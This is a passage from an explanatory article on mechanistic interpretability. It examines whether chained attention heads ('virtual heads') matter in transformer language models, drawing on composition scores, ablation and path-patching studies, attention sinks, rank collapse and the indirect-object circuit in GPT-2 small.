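where the θ_l are the fixed rotation frequencies, and the sizes A_l and phases φ_l hardly vary from token to token. The score depends almost entirely on the distance i−j, and a head attends two tokens back if its cosine waves reinforce one another at a distance of two. Most of the heads kept at least half of their usual attention at the chosen distance when the text consisted of random tokens, which supports this explanation.

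*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) separates out the contribution of position to GPT-2's attention scores and finds a general bias towards nearby tokens, which is less exact than attending to a token at one specific distance.

The 10% threshold is low, so a head that passes the test may still spread most of its attention elsewhere. The look-back-two head in the small two-layer model, for example, would pass for both one and two tokens back based on position alone. Even so, the kind of head whose absence prompted the 2021 suggestion is common in these three models. Virtual heads could still carry information from two tokens back, but these models have other ways to get it.

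### The subject of the previous clause

A chain may be more useful when each step is hard to learn. Elhage and colleagues note that a head can learn to attend to the start of the current clause or to the subject of a sentence, and that chaining could combine such abilities into "attend to the subject of the previous clause".

In "The nurse called, and the doctor came", suppose that head h1 copies information from the subject of each clause to its verb, so that "called" receives "nurse" and "came" receives "doctor". A later head, h2, attends from each verb to the verb of the previous clause. The virtual head h2∘h1 therefore moves "nurse" to "came" through "called". If h1 puts 0.7 of its attention at "called" on "nurse", and h2 puts 0.6 of its attention at "came" on "called", the virtual head puts 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 on "nurse" by this route. Neither real head has to learn to find the subject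 of the previous clause by itself.

There is evidence for the separate parts. Ferrando and colleagues review several findings that some heads attend to words in particular grammatical roles much more often than a random baseline would. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the role of head 3.2 in GPT-2 small (head 2 in layer 3, counting from zero) as "Subjects of predicates". That work uses sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

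Chained heads could pass information through the tokens at the ends of phrases. *Physics of Language Models* found that, once the effect of distance is removed, attention in its grammar-trained models is strong on tokens that end a phrase and drops quickly for the tokens around them. In Mareček and Rosa's translation models, long runs of words often attended to the same punctuation mark or conjunction. If one head copied information about the subject to such a token, later heads would be likely to attend to it there.

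These findings describe heads one at a time, so they don't show whether any later head reads the subject that an earlier one wrote.

### Small jobs

The third suggestion concerns the size of a head. Elhage and colleagues consider heads unwieldy for jobs that need to convey very little, such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first, second or third person, or checking verbs to see whether it is in the past, present or future tense. Three options fit easily into two dimensions, so a 64-dimensional head that did only one of these jobs would leave 62 dimensions unused.

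A virtual head could do such a job using less of the model's capacity. Suppose h1 moves many properties of a verb, including its tense, while h2 reads only the tense from what h1 wrote. Then h2∘h1 moves tense alone, and both heads can use their other dimensions for other work. But this efficiency applies only to the content moved. The virtual head's attention pattern is determined by those of the two real heads, so the attention they need for their other work must also happen to form a path from verbs to the places that need the tense.

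A real head can do several small jobs at once, so a model may not need a separate head for each. In models slightly larger than the ones they analysed in full, Elhage and colleagues often saw single heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), which examined GPT-2, likewise reports that "Most heads captured multiple types of patterns".

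## How much do virtual heads matter in small attention-only models?

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out that the number of paths through a model grows exponentially with depth, so writing the model as a sum of paths is useful only if a few of them account for most of the model's behavior. This is easiest to check in two-layer attention-only models, where every virtual head combines one head from each layer. With 12 heads per layer, there are only 144 virtual heads.

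Elhage and colleagues first examined the weights of one small attention-only model. Its composition scores, which compare what an earlier head writes with what a later head reads, suggested that it had no significant V-composition. But the contributions of its 144 virtual heads could still add up even if each was too small to notice, so the researchers also tested all the virtual heads together.

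Virtual heads have no outputs of their own, so they cannot simply be deleted. Running the multiplied-out equations with some terms missing would work in principle but would be very slow, and exponentially slower in deeper models. The researchers instead ran the ordinary model several times, feeding outputs from one run into the next.

### Four runs of a two-layer model

The first run is ordinary and records every head's attention pattern. All later runs reuse these patterns instead of computing new ones.

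In the second run, each head computes its output as usual, but the researcher saves this output and adds zeros to the residual stream in its place. The stream therefore contains only the embedding throughout, and the logits come from the direct path alone. Since every head in both layers reads only the embedding, each saved output is that head's single-head term.

In the third run, the researcher adds these saved outputs to the stream, which ends up containing the embedding plus the single-head terms of all 24 heads. The stream still lacks the virtual-head terms, because the saved second-layer outputs come from a run in which the first layer wrote nothing. In the third run, however, the second-layer heads can read first-layer outputs, so their new outputs include the virtual-head terms. The researcher saves these new outputs for the next run.

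The fourth run adds these newer outputs to the stream. A two-layer model has no chains of more than two heads, so this run produces the same logits as the first. In practice, one can skip it and use the first run's loss.

A model with one head per layer and a one-dimensional stream illustrates the arithmetic. Every token has the embedding 1, so it doesn't matter where the heads attend. Head h1 multiplies its input by 0.5, and h2 multiplies its input by 0.4.

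```
        h1 computes   h2 computes   added to stream   final stream
run 2       0.5           0.4          0   + 0            1
run 3       0.5           0.6          0.5 + 0.4          1.9
run 4       0.5           0.6          0.5 + 0.6          2.1
```

In run 2, h2 reads 1 and computes 0.4. In run 3, it reads 1 + 0.5 and computes 0.6, but the 0.6 doesn't enter the stream until run 4. The last step, from 1.9 to 2.1, adds 0.2, which is the strength of the virtual head (0.5 × 0.4).

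The same thing happens in deeper models. If the stream contains chains of up to two heads, a later head that reads it computes chains of up to three, and the next run adds those to the stream. Separating every order in an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads would take only 13 runs in total, even though the model has trillions of paths.

After each run, the researcher computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. The fall in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the marginal effect of the single heads, and the fall from run 3 to run 4 is the marginal effect of the virtual heads. This method measures all paths of the same order together, whereas Dong and colleagues isolated individual paths.

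The method depends on freezing the attention patterns. Without this step, an induction head's keys in run 2 would lack the previous-token head's output, so the induction head would attend to the wrong place. Run 3 would then add the output of this misdirected head, and the difference between runs 3 and 4 would wrongly include the loss of K-composition in the measured effect of virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition instead.

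### Second-layer heads matter most

The virtual heads had a small marginal effect on the loss. Elhage and colleagues concluded that anyone trying to understand a two-layer attention-only model should start with the direct path and the single heads. They then split the single-head terms by layer and identified the second layer as the one to study.

The first layer still matters, because the second-layer induction heads depend on a previous-token head in the first layer, even though their effect on predictions is attributed entirely to them when attention patterns are frozen. The model gains from having two layers mostly because first-layer heads affect where second-layer heads attend, and much less because second-layer heads pass on what first-layer heads have moved.

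### What the loss figures can miss

The algorithm always adds short chains before long ones, which affects how much credit it gives each chain length. Logits add up across paths, but the loss is not a linear function of the logits. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens. The direct path gives them equal logits, the single heads raise the correct token's logit by 3, and the virtual heads raise it by another 3. Adding the single heads lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.049, and then adding the virtual heads lowers it from 0.049 to 0.002. The single heads appear to contribute 14 times as much even though both raise the logit by the same amount, and adding the virtual heads first would reverse the result.

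A small marginal effect means that virtual heads add little to what the direct path and single heads already provide. Virtual heads might still work well without the single heads. To test this with the same saved outputs, one could subtract the final stream of run 3 from that of run 4, which leaves only the virtual-head terms, and add the difference to the embedding.

Measuring all 144 virtual heads together can also hide opposing effects. If some lower the loss while others raise it, the total effect could be small even though a few virtual heads are valuable.

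The shortened runs also give later layers inputs that never occur in normal use. This matters because these models aren't purely linear: they apply layer normalisation whenever they read from the stream. For example, first-layer heads might normally lengthen the vector at some position from 10 to 12.5. They add nothing in run 2, so layer normalisation divides the second layer's input by too small a number, and the saved outputs are 25% larger than the single-head terms in the normal run. Run 3 adds these larger outputs, while run 4 adds outputs of the correct size, so the difference between the two runs reflects a change of scale as well as the effect of the virtual heads. Freezing the divisors as well would fix this, but the published steps freeze only the attention patterns.

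Finally, an average loss can hide a large effect on a few tokens. If a virtual head raised the probability of the correct token from 10% to 74%, the loss on that token would fall by 2. But if this happened for only one token in a thousand, the average loss would fall by 0.002. So a virtual head could matter a great deal in, say, one kind of computer code and barely change the average loss on general text.

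### The error in the composition diagram

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a more serious problem with the original evidence from the weights, a bug in their software that had affected the diagram of composition scores.

The bug came from a shortcut for computing eigenvalues, which relies on AB and BA having the same non-zero ones. The software applied the same rule to the Frobenius norm, for which it doesn't hold:

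```
A         B         AB        BA

0  1      1  0      0  0      0  1
0  0      0  0      0  0      0  0
```

Here AB has norm 0 and BA has norm 1.

For V-composition, the score should use the norm of W_O2·W_V2·W_O1·W_V1. The bug could move the first factor to the end, giving W_V2·W_O1·W_V1·W_O2. This product still contains W_V2·W_O1, which measures how much of h1's output h2 reads, but it also contains W_V1·W_O2, which measures how much of h2's output h1 would read, even though h1 runs before h2. If h1 reads dimension 1 and writes to dimension 2, and h2 reads dimension 2 and writes to dimension 3, the correct score is 1. The faulty formula gives 0 because h1 doesn't read dimension 3.

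The faulty score could therefore miss strong V-composition entirely. It happened to work well for induction heads because it was high when an induction head's query used the same part of the stream as the data moved by the previous-token head, which is how the two heads match tokens. So the original diagram showed little besides K-composition between a single first-layer head and several induction heads.

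The corrected diagram still shows that connection, along with some others. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues consider this consistent with the more complex induction circuits they had seen in other models, where heads match more than one preceding token. They acknowledge that the model has more composition than they first thought, but don't single out V-composition as part of the change.

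No other diagram was affected, and the term-importance algorithm doesn't use composition scores. Its results were first a check on those scores and are now the better evidence that virtual heads matter little in this model.

### What induction heads read through their values

Researchers have also tested V-composition at induction heads specifically, using causal scrubbing. This method tests a claim about which inputs matter by replacing the inputs that the claim implies are irrelevant with the corresponding inputs from another text. If the claim is right, the loss should barely change.

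Their attention-only model had two layers of eight heads, including two induction heads in the second layer. Like the 2021 models, it used positional information only in queries and keys. They measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens for which induction tends to predict the next token better than the current token alone does. The normal loss on these examples was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when both induction heads produced their outputs from an unrelated text. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

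In the usual account of induction, the value input needs only the token embeddings. To test this, the researchers kept the correct embeddings in the value input but took the first-layer outputs from the other text, leaving the queries and keys unchanged. This recovered 90% of the gap, so the usual account is nearly right, but the first layer also contributes something through the values.

They suspected that the missing part came from heads that attend to the current position. Many first-layer heads do this to a large extent, so the second layer receives both the embedding of "Potter" and several transformed copies of it at that position. An induction head could learn to read these copies too. The refined hypothesis let the value input include what first-layer heads took from the current token. The attention weights still came from the other text, so the induction heads could use the typical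 amount of self-attention but not how it varied with the actual text. The refined hypothesis recovered 97%.

| What the value input takes from the correct text | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings only | 90% |
| Token embeddings, plus what first-layer heads take from the current token | 97% |

The transformed copies are an unusual case of V-composition. If h1 attends entirely to its own position, its pattern A1 is the identity matrix, and A2·A1 is A2. The virtual head then moves information between the same positions as the induction head does alone, and only its OV matrix is different. It may help the model recognise or copy "Potter" more accurately, but it doesn't bring in anything from a third position. Most of the V-composition in these induction heads seems to be of this kind. The remaining 3% covers everything else the first layer contributes through the values,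 including any chain that passes through an intermediate position.

The term-importance algorithm counts h2∘h1 as a second-order term whether h1 moves content from 50 tokens back or rewrites content already at the current token. Its figure for virtual heads, though small, may therefore overstate how much information they relay across the text.

These percentages are not exact shares, because replacing an input with one from another text can give a head wrong information as well as remove useful information. The researchers note that a score can exceed 100% or fall below zero. The experiment also covers only two heads, on tokens chosen to suit induction. Still, the values were the simplest of the three inputs to explain. The first hypothesis for the keys, that only the previous-token head matters, recovered 79%, and the first for the queries, that only the embeddings matter, recovered 51%.

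### Small models that do rely on V-composition

Other two-layer models depend more on V-composition. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports experiments that keep only two heads active, one from each layer. Holding the second-layer attention patterns at their normal values removes the effect of first-layer heads that only help with matching, so any remaining differences reflect V-composition. In this test, first-layer head 6 was the most important source of V-composition. When the second-layer values were held fixed instead, the strongest pair was first-layer head 2, a previous-token head, and second-layer head 3, which reached 90% performance.

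The same model's composition scores also show both connections to second-layer head 3, from head 2 through the keys and from head 6 through the values. But these scores are much noisier than the ablations, which is another reason to trust the 2021 ablation over the 2021 diagram.

A model with fewer heads and a narrower task can depend almost completely on V-composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a model with two layers of one head each, trained only to predict the right name in a sentence. Removing V-composition lowered the model's accuracy by about 93%.

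## How large are virtual heads in deeper models, and what weakens them?

Virtual heads contributed little to the two-layer model of 2021, but that model had only 144 of them. GPT-2 small has 9,504 two-head chains and far more longer ones, so the combined effect of its virtual heads could be larger even if each one is weak. The strength of a typical chain depends on whether the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to, and on how much attention both heads give to uninformative tokens. It also depends on how much the residual stream grows between the two layers, and on how much repeated averaging blurs the tokens together.

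### Heads that use different directions

Suppose that two heads have random weights. In a stream with d_model dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/d_model of its squared length along any other given direction. The expected size of the combined OV matrix is therefore

E‖W_OV2·W_OV1‖² = ‖W_OV2‖² · ‖W_OV1‖² / d_model

and the composition score, which divides the norm of the product by the two separate norms, comes out at about 1/√d_model. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 0.036.

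A random pair's score looks negligible because even two heads that match perfectly across 64 equally strong directions score only 0.125. The random pair reaches 29% of that because h2 reads 64 of the 768 dimensions. A random vector has 1/12 of its squared length in those 64 dimensions, and the square root of 1/12 is 0.29.

These accidental contributions also add up. If each of 12 heads in an earlier layer delivered 1/12 of its squared length, h2 would pick up about as much from all of them together as from one perfectly matched head, but as a mixture of unrelated content. A wider model with 32 heads per layer has the same problem, because each earlier head delivers only 1/32 of its squared length by chance but there are 32 of them.

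Unrelated content acts as noise, so one would expect training to reduce it. Elhage and colleagues did report that most pairs of heads in their two-layer model composed much less than random matrices would. This remark needs some caution because it accompanied the diagram with the software bug.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the OV matrices of different heads. All but one pair overlapped about as much as random matrices do. When the matrices were weighted by the data that passes through them, the heads seemed to read from fairly distinct directions and write to slightly less distinct ones, though both effects were very weak. This comparison doesn't measure virtual heads, because it doesn't multiply an earlier head's matrix by a later one's. But if several heads write to overlapping directions, a later head that reads one head's output will also pick up some of the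 others'.

Some pairs can also compose strongly even when the average is low. If only 1% of the pairs in GPT-2 small did, that would still be 95 virtual heads.

### Attention resting on the first token

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Suppose that h1 and h2 each put 80% of their attention there and spread the rest over other tokens. The virtual head's attention then divides as follows:

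```
h2 attends to      where h1 had attended to      share
first token        first token                   0.80
another token      first token                   0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
another token      another token                 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
```

In the top line, h1 attends entirely to the first token because the causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself. So 96% of the virtual head's attention is on the first token, and only 4% moves information between the other tokens. A single head that puts 80% of its attention on the first token would leave 20% for the others, and a chain of three such heads would leave 0.8%.

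The 96% carries almost no information about the text. Nothing comes before the first token, so its vector depends on that token alone, and many models start every text with the same marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The sink therefore contributes a small, nearly constant vector.

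An 80% share is realistic for large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token, averaged over 170 prompts. The last column of this table is an estimate of how many pairs contain no such head, assuming the remaining heads are spread evenly through the layers.

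| Llama 3.1 model | Heads | Heads above 80% | All pairs | Pairs with no such head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,024 | 46% | 508,000 | 148,000 (29%) |
| 70B | 5,120 | 73% | 12.9 million | 910,000 (7%) |
| 405B | 16,128 | 78% | 129 million | 6.1 million (5%) |

The share of unaffected pairs falls as the models grow, but the number of unaffected pairs rises about fortyfold. The estimate is rough because Barbero and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers are much more active than the rest.

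Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, measured the share of attention that each head gives to its most-attended position, which need not be the first, in nine smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models. The average share peaked at 57% to 78%, depending on the model. It was below 20% in the earliest layers, and in GPT-2 XL it passed 50% only at 60% of the model's depth. Chains that start and end in early layers should therefore lose less to concentrated attention than later ones. These figures come from one independent researcher and short texts of 128 tokens.

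Averaging over positions can also make a chain look weaker than it is at the positions where it operates. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. Suppose that h1 and h2 both work like this, each fully active at one position in five. Their average attention to the first token is again 80%. If h2, whenever it is active, attends to a position where h1 was also active, the chain works at full strength at one position in five, and its average strength is 20% instead of 4%. If h2 never attends to a position where h1 was active, the chain moves nothing.

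### A growing residual stream

In many models, later layers write larger vectors than earlier ones. Through most of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the length of the residual stream vectors grows by about 4.5% per layer. Layer normalisation divides by this growing length before each layer reads the stream, so what h1 wrote makes up a smaller and smaller share of the input to later layers:

| Layers between h1 and h2 | Share that remains |
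|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 30 | 27% |

The residual stream grows much faster in GPT-2 small, where the spread of its entries rises from about 2 to nearly 16 over 11 layers. By the last layer, the first layer's output has fallen to about an eighth of its original share of the stream. In some of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models, however, the stream vector gets shorter in the later layers.

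One proposed explanation is that a layer can't easily erase old content, because it reads only the normalised stream, which doesn't show how large a vector it would have to subtract. It's easier to write new content at a larger size, which makes the old content a smaller share of the stream. The weights of GPT-2 XL are consistent with this explanation, since the norms of its OV matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs.

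However, growth reduces the share of everything already in the stream, including the embedding and whatever h1 sends directly to the logits, so it doesn't weaken virtual heads in particular. If growth were 4.5% from the start, a head in layer 40 would read the embedding at 17% of its original share, but the output of a head in layer 39 at 96%. Growth therefore weakens chains whose heads are far apart, but favours chains of nearby heads over single heads that read the embedding directly.

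Layers evidently still use outputs from more than ten layers earlier, despite their reduced share. In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, each layer could read only what the previous k layers had written. The loss was nearly 9 with the smallest k and approached the normal 3.14 as k increased, improving most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the importance of older outputs, because the first k layers work normally, so a larger k also leaves more of the model untouched. It also cuts off MLP outputs and the inputs to queries and keys, so the loss can't be attributed to virtual heads.

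### Averages of averages

Each attention head takes a weighted average over tokens, and repeated averaging makes the results more alike. In this example, two heads each spread their attention evenly over all the tokens available to them:

```
A1 = A2                        A2·A1

1     0     0     0            1     0     0     0
0.50  0.50  0     0            0.75  0.25  0     0
0.33  0.33  0.33  0            0.61  0.28  0.11  0
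0.25  0.25  0.25  0.25         0.52  0.27  0.15  0.06
```

The bottom two rows of the product differ less than the bottom two rows of either factor, so the virtual head writes more similar vectors to those two positions than a single head would. The causal mask also shifts weight towards the first token.

Dong and colleagues prove how fast this happens in a network made only of attention layers, without skip connections or MLP layers. They subtract from every token the single vector that best fits them all and measure the size of what is left, r. If r is zero, all tokens have become identical. For L layers of H heads,

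r_L ≤ (4βH / √d_qk)^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L)

where β is an upper limit on the size of each head's weights, and d_qk is the dimension of its queries and keys. If the bracket is 0.5 and r starts at 1, the bound is 0.5 after one layer, 0.06 after two and 0.0001 after three.

The powers of three arise because the differences between tokens enter attention three times, through the query, the key and the value. When these differences are small, halving them cuts the differences that remain after the next layer to about an eighth. By contrast, multiplying fixed attention patterns shrinks the differences by only a roughly constant factor at each step. As a rule of thumb, Dong and colleagues expect a thousandfold reduction to take about a dozen steps at this constant rate, but only two or three at the cubic rate.

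The theorem guarantees collapse only if 4βH is less than √d_qk and the tokens start out similar enough. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions, β would have to be below 1/6. In practice, collapse seems to be much more common than these conditions suggest. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran the models on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, the tokens quickly became alike in all three. MLP layers can slow collapse in theory, because they can enlarge the differences between tokens, but they didn't seem to help here. Dong and colleagues point out that these MLP layers were receiving inputs unlike those they received in training.

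*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* disputes Dong and colleagues' claim that layer normalisation makes no difference here. According to Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, the paper shows that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from one to full.

Skip connections prevent the collapse because one path bypasses every layer and keeps the tokens distinct. Dong and colleagues infer that a transformer with skip connections relies mostly on short paths, because the long ones still collapse. But the theorem's fast rate of collapse doesn't apply to virtual heads in an ordinary transformer. In the theorem, each layer computes its attention from tokens that previous layers have already made similar, which makes the rows of its attention pattern similar too. In an ordinary transformer, h2 computes its attention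 from the whole residual stream, where the tokens are still distinct, so its pattern can stay sharp. That leaves only the slower effect of multiplying patterns, which has little effect on sharp patterns such as those of two previous-token heads.

### Testing paths by length

The path-length experiments of Dong and colleagues, in which short paths predicted well and long ones barely beat guessing, are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They trained six-layer models with two or three heads per layer on three tasks:

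- memorising random binary labels for every token in 500 English sentences
- sorting eight letters into alphabetical order
- deciding which of ten points lie on the edge of the smallest convex shape that contains them all

After training each model normally, they added up the outputs of random sets of paths of the same length and made predictions from this sum alone. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. The path through no heads did about as badly as the long paths, because it can't combine information from different tokens.

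The test puts longer paths at a disadvantage, though. A model with six layers of two heads has only 12 paths through one head but 160 through three. Ten random paths of each length would include most of the single-head paths but only 6% of the three-head ones. If the three-head paths each contribute a small part of a useful total, a small sample would miss most of it. Longer paths might also work by correcting what shorter paths predict, in which case they would look useless when tested alone. The models were also small and the tasks artificial, and two of the tasks don't involve language.

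### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues connect this averaging to attention sinks. They argue that deep models risk mixing tokens too much on long texts, and that directing attention to the first token limits the mixing.

Their argument starts from a bound on how much a small change to one token can affect the final vector at another. The bound adds up the products of attention weights along every route between the two tokens, including routes that skip layers. The patterns of virtual heads consist of the same products. Like the frozen-pattern analysis, the derivation ignores how the change affects attention. When most heads put most of their attention on the first token, the products along routes between other tokens become small. On this account, the weakness of most chains helps the model by stopping small changes from spreading everywhere.

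To test this, the researchers changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the representations of the other tokens changed. The change spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text, which normally serves as the sink. The wider spread may partly reflect general damage to the model. In small models they had trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

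Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different text lengths. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed strong ones, and all reached similar losses. This fits the idea that longer texts create more mixing to suppress, but it doesn't rule out simpler explanations, such as that heads searching for rare patterns in long texts more often need a default token to attend to.

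The causes of weakness therefore overlap, so multiplying their separate figures would count some of the same loss twice. The figures also describe typical pairs, but training could produce a pair of nearby heads that share directions and attend sharply at the right moments, and none of these causes would weaken that pair much. Finding out whether such pairs matter requires interventions on trained models.

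### Skipping whole layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) removed layers one at a time, mainly from Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how the later layers responded. They used ten maths problems from GSM8K because earlier studies had found maths especially sensitive to missing layers.

They first ran the model normally and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. Then they ran it again with one layer skipped, so that the stream passed that layer unchanged. For each later layer, they divided the size of the change in its contribution by the size of its normal contribution. They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that they would still detect layers that depend on the skipped one only occasionally.

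Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, although those layers mattered just as much for the model's predictions. The second-half layers seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another.

Csordás and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that bears more directly on virtual heads. They skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only at later positions, so any effect had to travel through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.

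This limits how much virtual heads can do when h1 is in the second half. Skipping h1's whole layer at the earlier positions removes what h1 wrote there for h2 to move onward. Almost nothing changes later, so these virtual heads have weak effects, unless those effects happen to cancel against others. The test also removes everything else in the layer, such as MLP outputs and inputs to later queries and keys, so the effect of the virtual heads alone is probably even smaller.

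In an 80-layer model, ruling out relays that start in the second half removes the 780 pairs of layers that lie entirely in that half, about a quarter of the 3,160 total. It removes a larger share of longer chains, because a relay could use at most one head from the second half, as its last step. Half of the possible sets of three layers would remain, and no chain could have more than 41 heads. The average path in a model of this size goes through about 79 heads, so nearly all paths would be ruled out.

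For the first half, the experiment can't separate virtual heads from other interactions. Csordás and colleagues also ran a more local test by subtracting one layer's output from the input to each later layer, without letting the change spread further. They found a few pairs of layers, not always close together, with strong effects on future tokens. They interpret these as mechanisms like induction heads, which work mainly through K-composition.

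Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models depend more on deeper layers for harder maths problems or for questions that need more steps of reasoning, as we would expect if those layers built on earlier results. However, small transformers that they trained from scratch on maths alone did use more layers for problems with more steps. Llama's limited use of depth may therefore come from how it was trained, and other models could make more use of long chains.

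### Large weights with little effect

Measuring a model's weights is much easier than running interventions, but it can be a poor guide to which connections matter. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic's interpretability team in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied out its matrices into about 331 million virtual weights, each a single number that directly connects two things, such as an input token and the logit of an output token.

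Despite the similar name, the study's virtual weights include no virtual heads. The model's four attention heads are all in the same layer, so none of these weights passes through two heads in a row. Some pass through one head on the way from an input token to a logit or to a feature of the MLP layer. Others describe how a head compares queries and keys, and the rest bypass attention.

The researchers gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss. Both can differ greatly from the weight's size. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a logit raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, but its effect is tiny because other paths usually outweigh it. The researchers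 attribute such weights to the limited width of the residual stream, which forces many connections to share the same dimensions.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms), compared with a total loss of about 3.4. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights by size, smallest first, raised the loss far more.

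Most weights had almost no effect individually, but many still helped slightly. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful, meaning that removing the weight would have raised the loss. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness.

These percentages don't carry over to virtual heads, so they don't show that 70% of the virtual heads in a larger model are dispensable. The lesson about size is more likely to carry over. A virtual head's OV matrix is also a product of matrices that share a narrow stream, so it too can contain large entries for combinations of tokens that never occur. Such entries could produce a high composition score, and a connection that the model relies on could have only a modest score.

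### No total for a large model

No published study appears to measure the total share that virtual heads contribute in a large language model. The available studies measure something narrower or broader. For example, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that feed a given head in GPT-2 small, separately for different kinds of composition. A ranking identifies the strongest connections but doesn't show how much of the model's output depends on them. A high rank can also mean little. When the rankings include the first layer, two heads that detect repeated tokens rank near the top, but they write at every position, even on comparison texts where the task gives them nothing to detect.

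In deeper models, MLP layers are a bigger obstacle to measuring virtual heads than computing time is. The 2021 algorithm, which adds up chains by length, would need only 81 runs for an 80-layer model. But if a researcher treated the MLP layers' recorded outputs as new starting points, a route from h1 through an MLP layer to h2 would count as the work of a single head. Recomputing the MLP outputs in every run would avoid this, but the model's output would no longer split into separate paths. Any total would therefore depend partly on how the researcher chose to count routes through the MLP layers.

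## Do virtual heads help GPT-2 small pick the right name?

Some of the best-documented virtual heads in a real language model help GPT-2 small finish sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for this. They built test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Their main measure, the logit difference, is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

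A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The model predicts the name at the final "to", but a head at that position can only compare "to" with earlier tokens, not the two Johns with each other. A head at the second "John" can compare them, and another head then has to move the result to "to". Both steps carry information forward through the text, so a virtual head can perform them.

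### Replacing a single connection

Because ablation can't isolate a single connection, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. They paired each sentence with a comparison text containing three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats there, so a head that signals repetition has nothing to signal. Testing whether head h1 matters to the values of a later head h2 takes three steps:

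1. Run the model on both texts and record every head's output.
2. Run the original text again with every head's output held at its recorded value, except that h1's output comes from the comparison text. Save the values that h2 would compute from this altered residual stream.
3. Run the original text once more, giving h2 the saved values and letting everything after it respond normally.

The researchers measured how much the connection matters by the fall in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of texts. In the second step, the other heads are frozen, so the change can't reach h2 through a third head. The queries and keys of h2 also stay the same, so its attention pattern doesn't change. This comes close to removing only the virtual head h2∘h1, but the MLP layers between the two heads are recomputed, so the result includes any effect that passes through them.

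### From the first "John" to the final "to"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 heads. Four groups of these heads matter most here. Head numbers give the layer first, and the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Group | Heads | Position where they act | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
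| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |

The name movers copy the name they attend to, and on average they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". This attention depends on the S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

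On average, the S-inhibition heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Of their three inputs, the values mattered most, and patching the queries had no significant effect. The four heads with a significant effect through the values were the two duplicate-token heads and the two induction heads.

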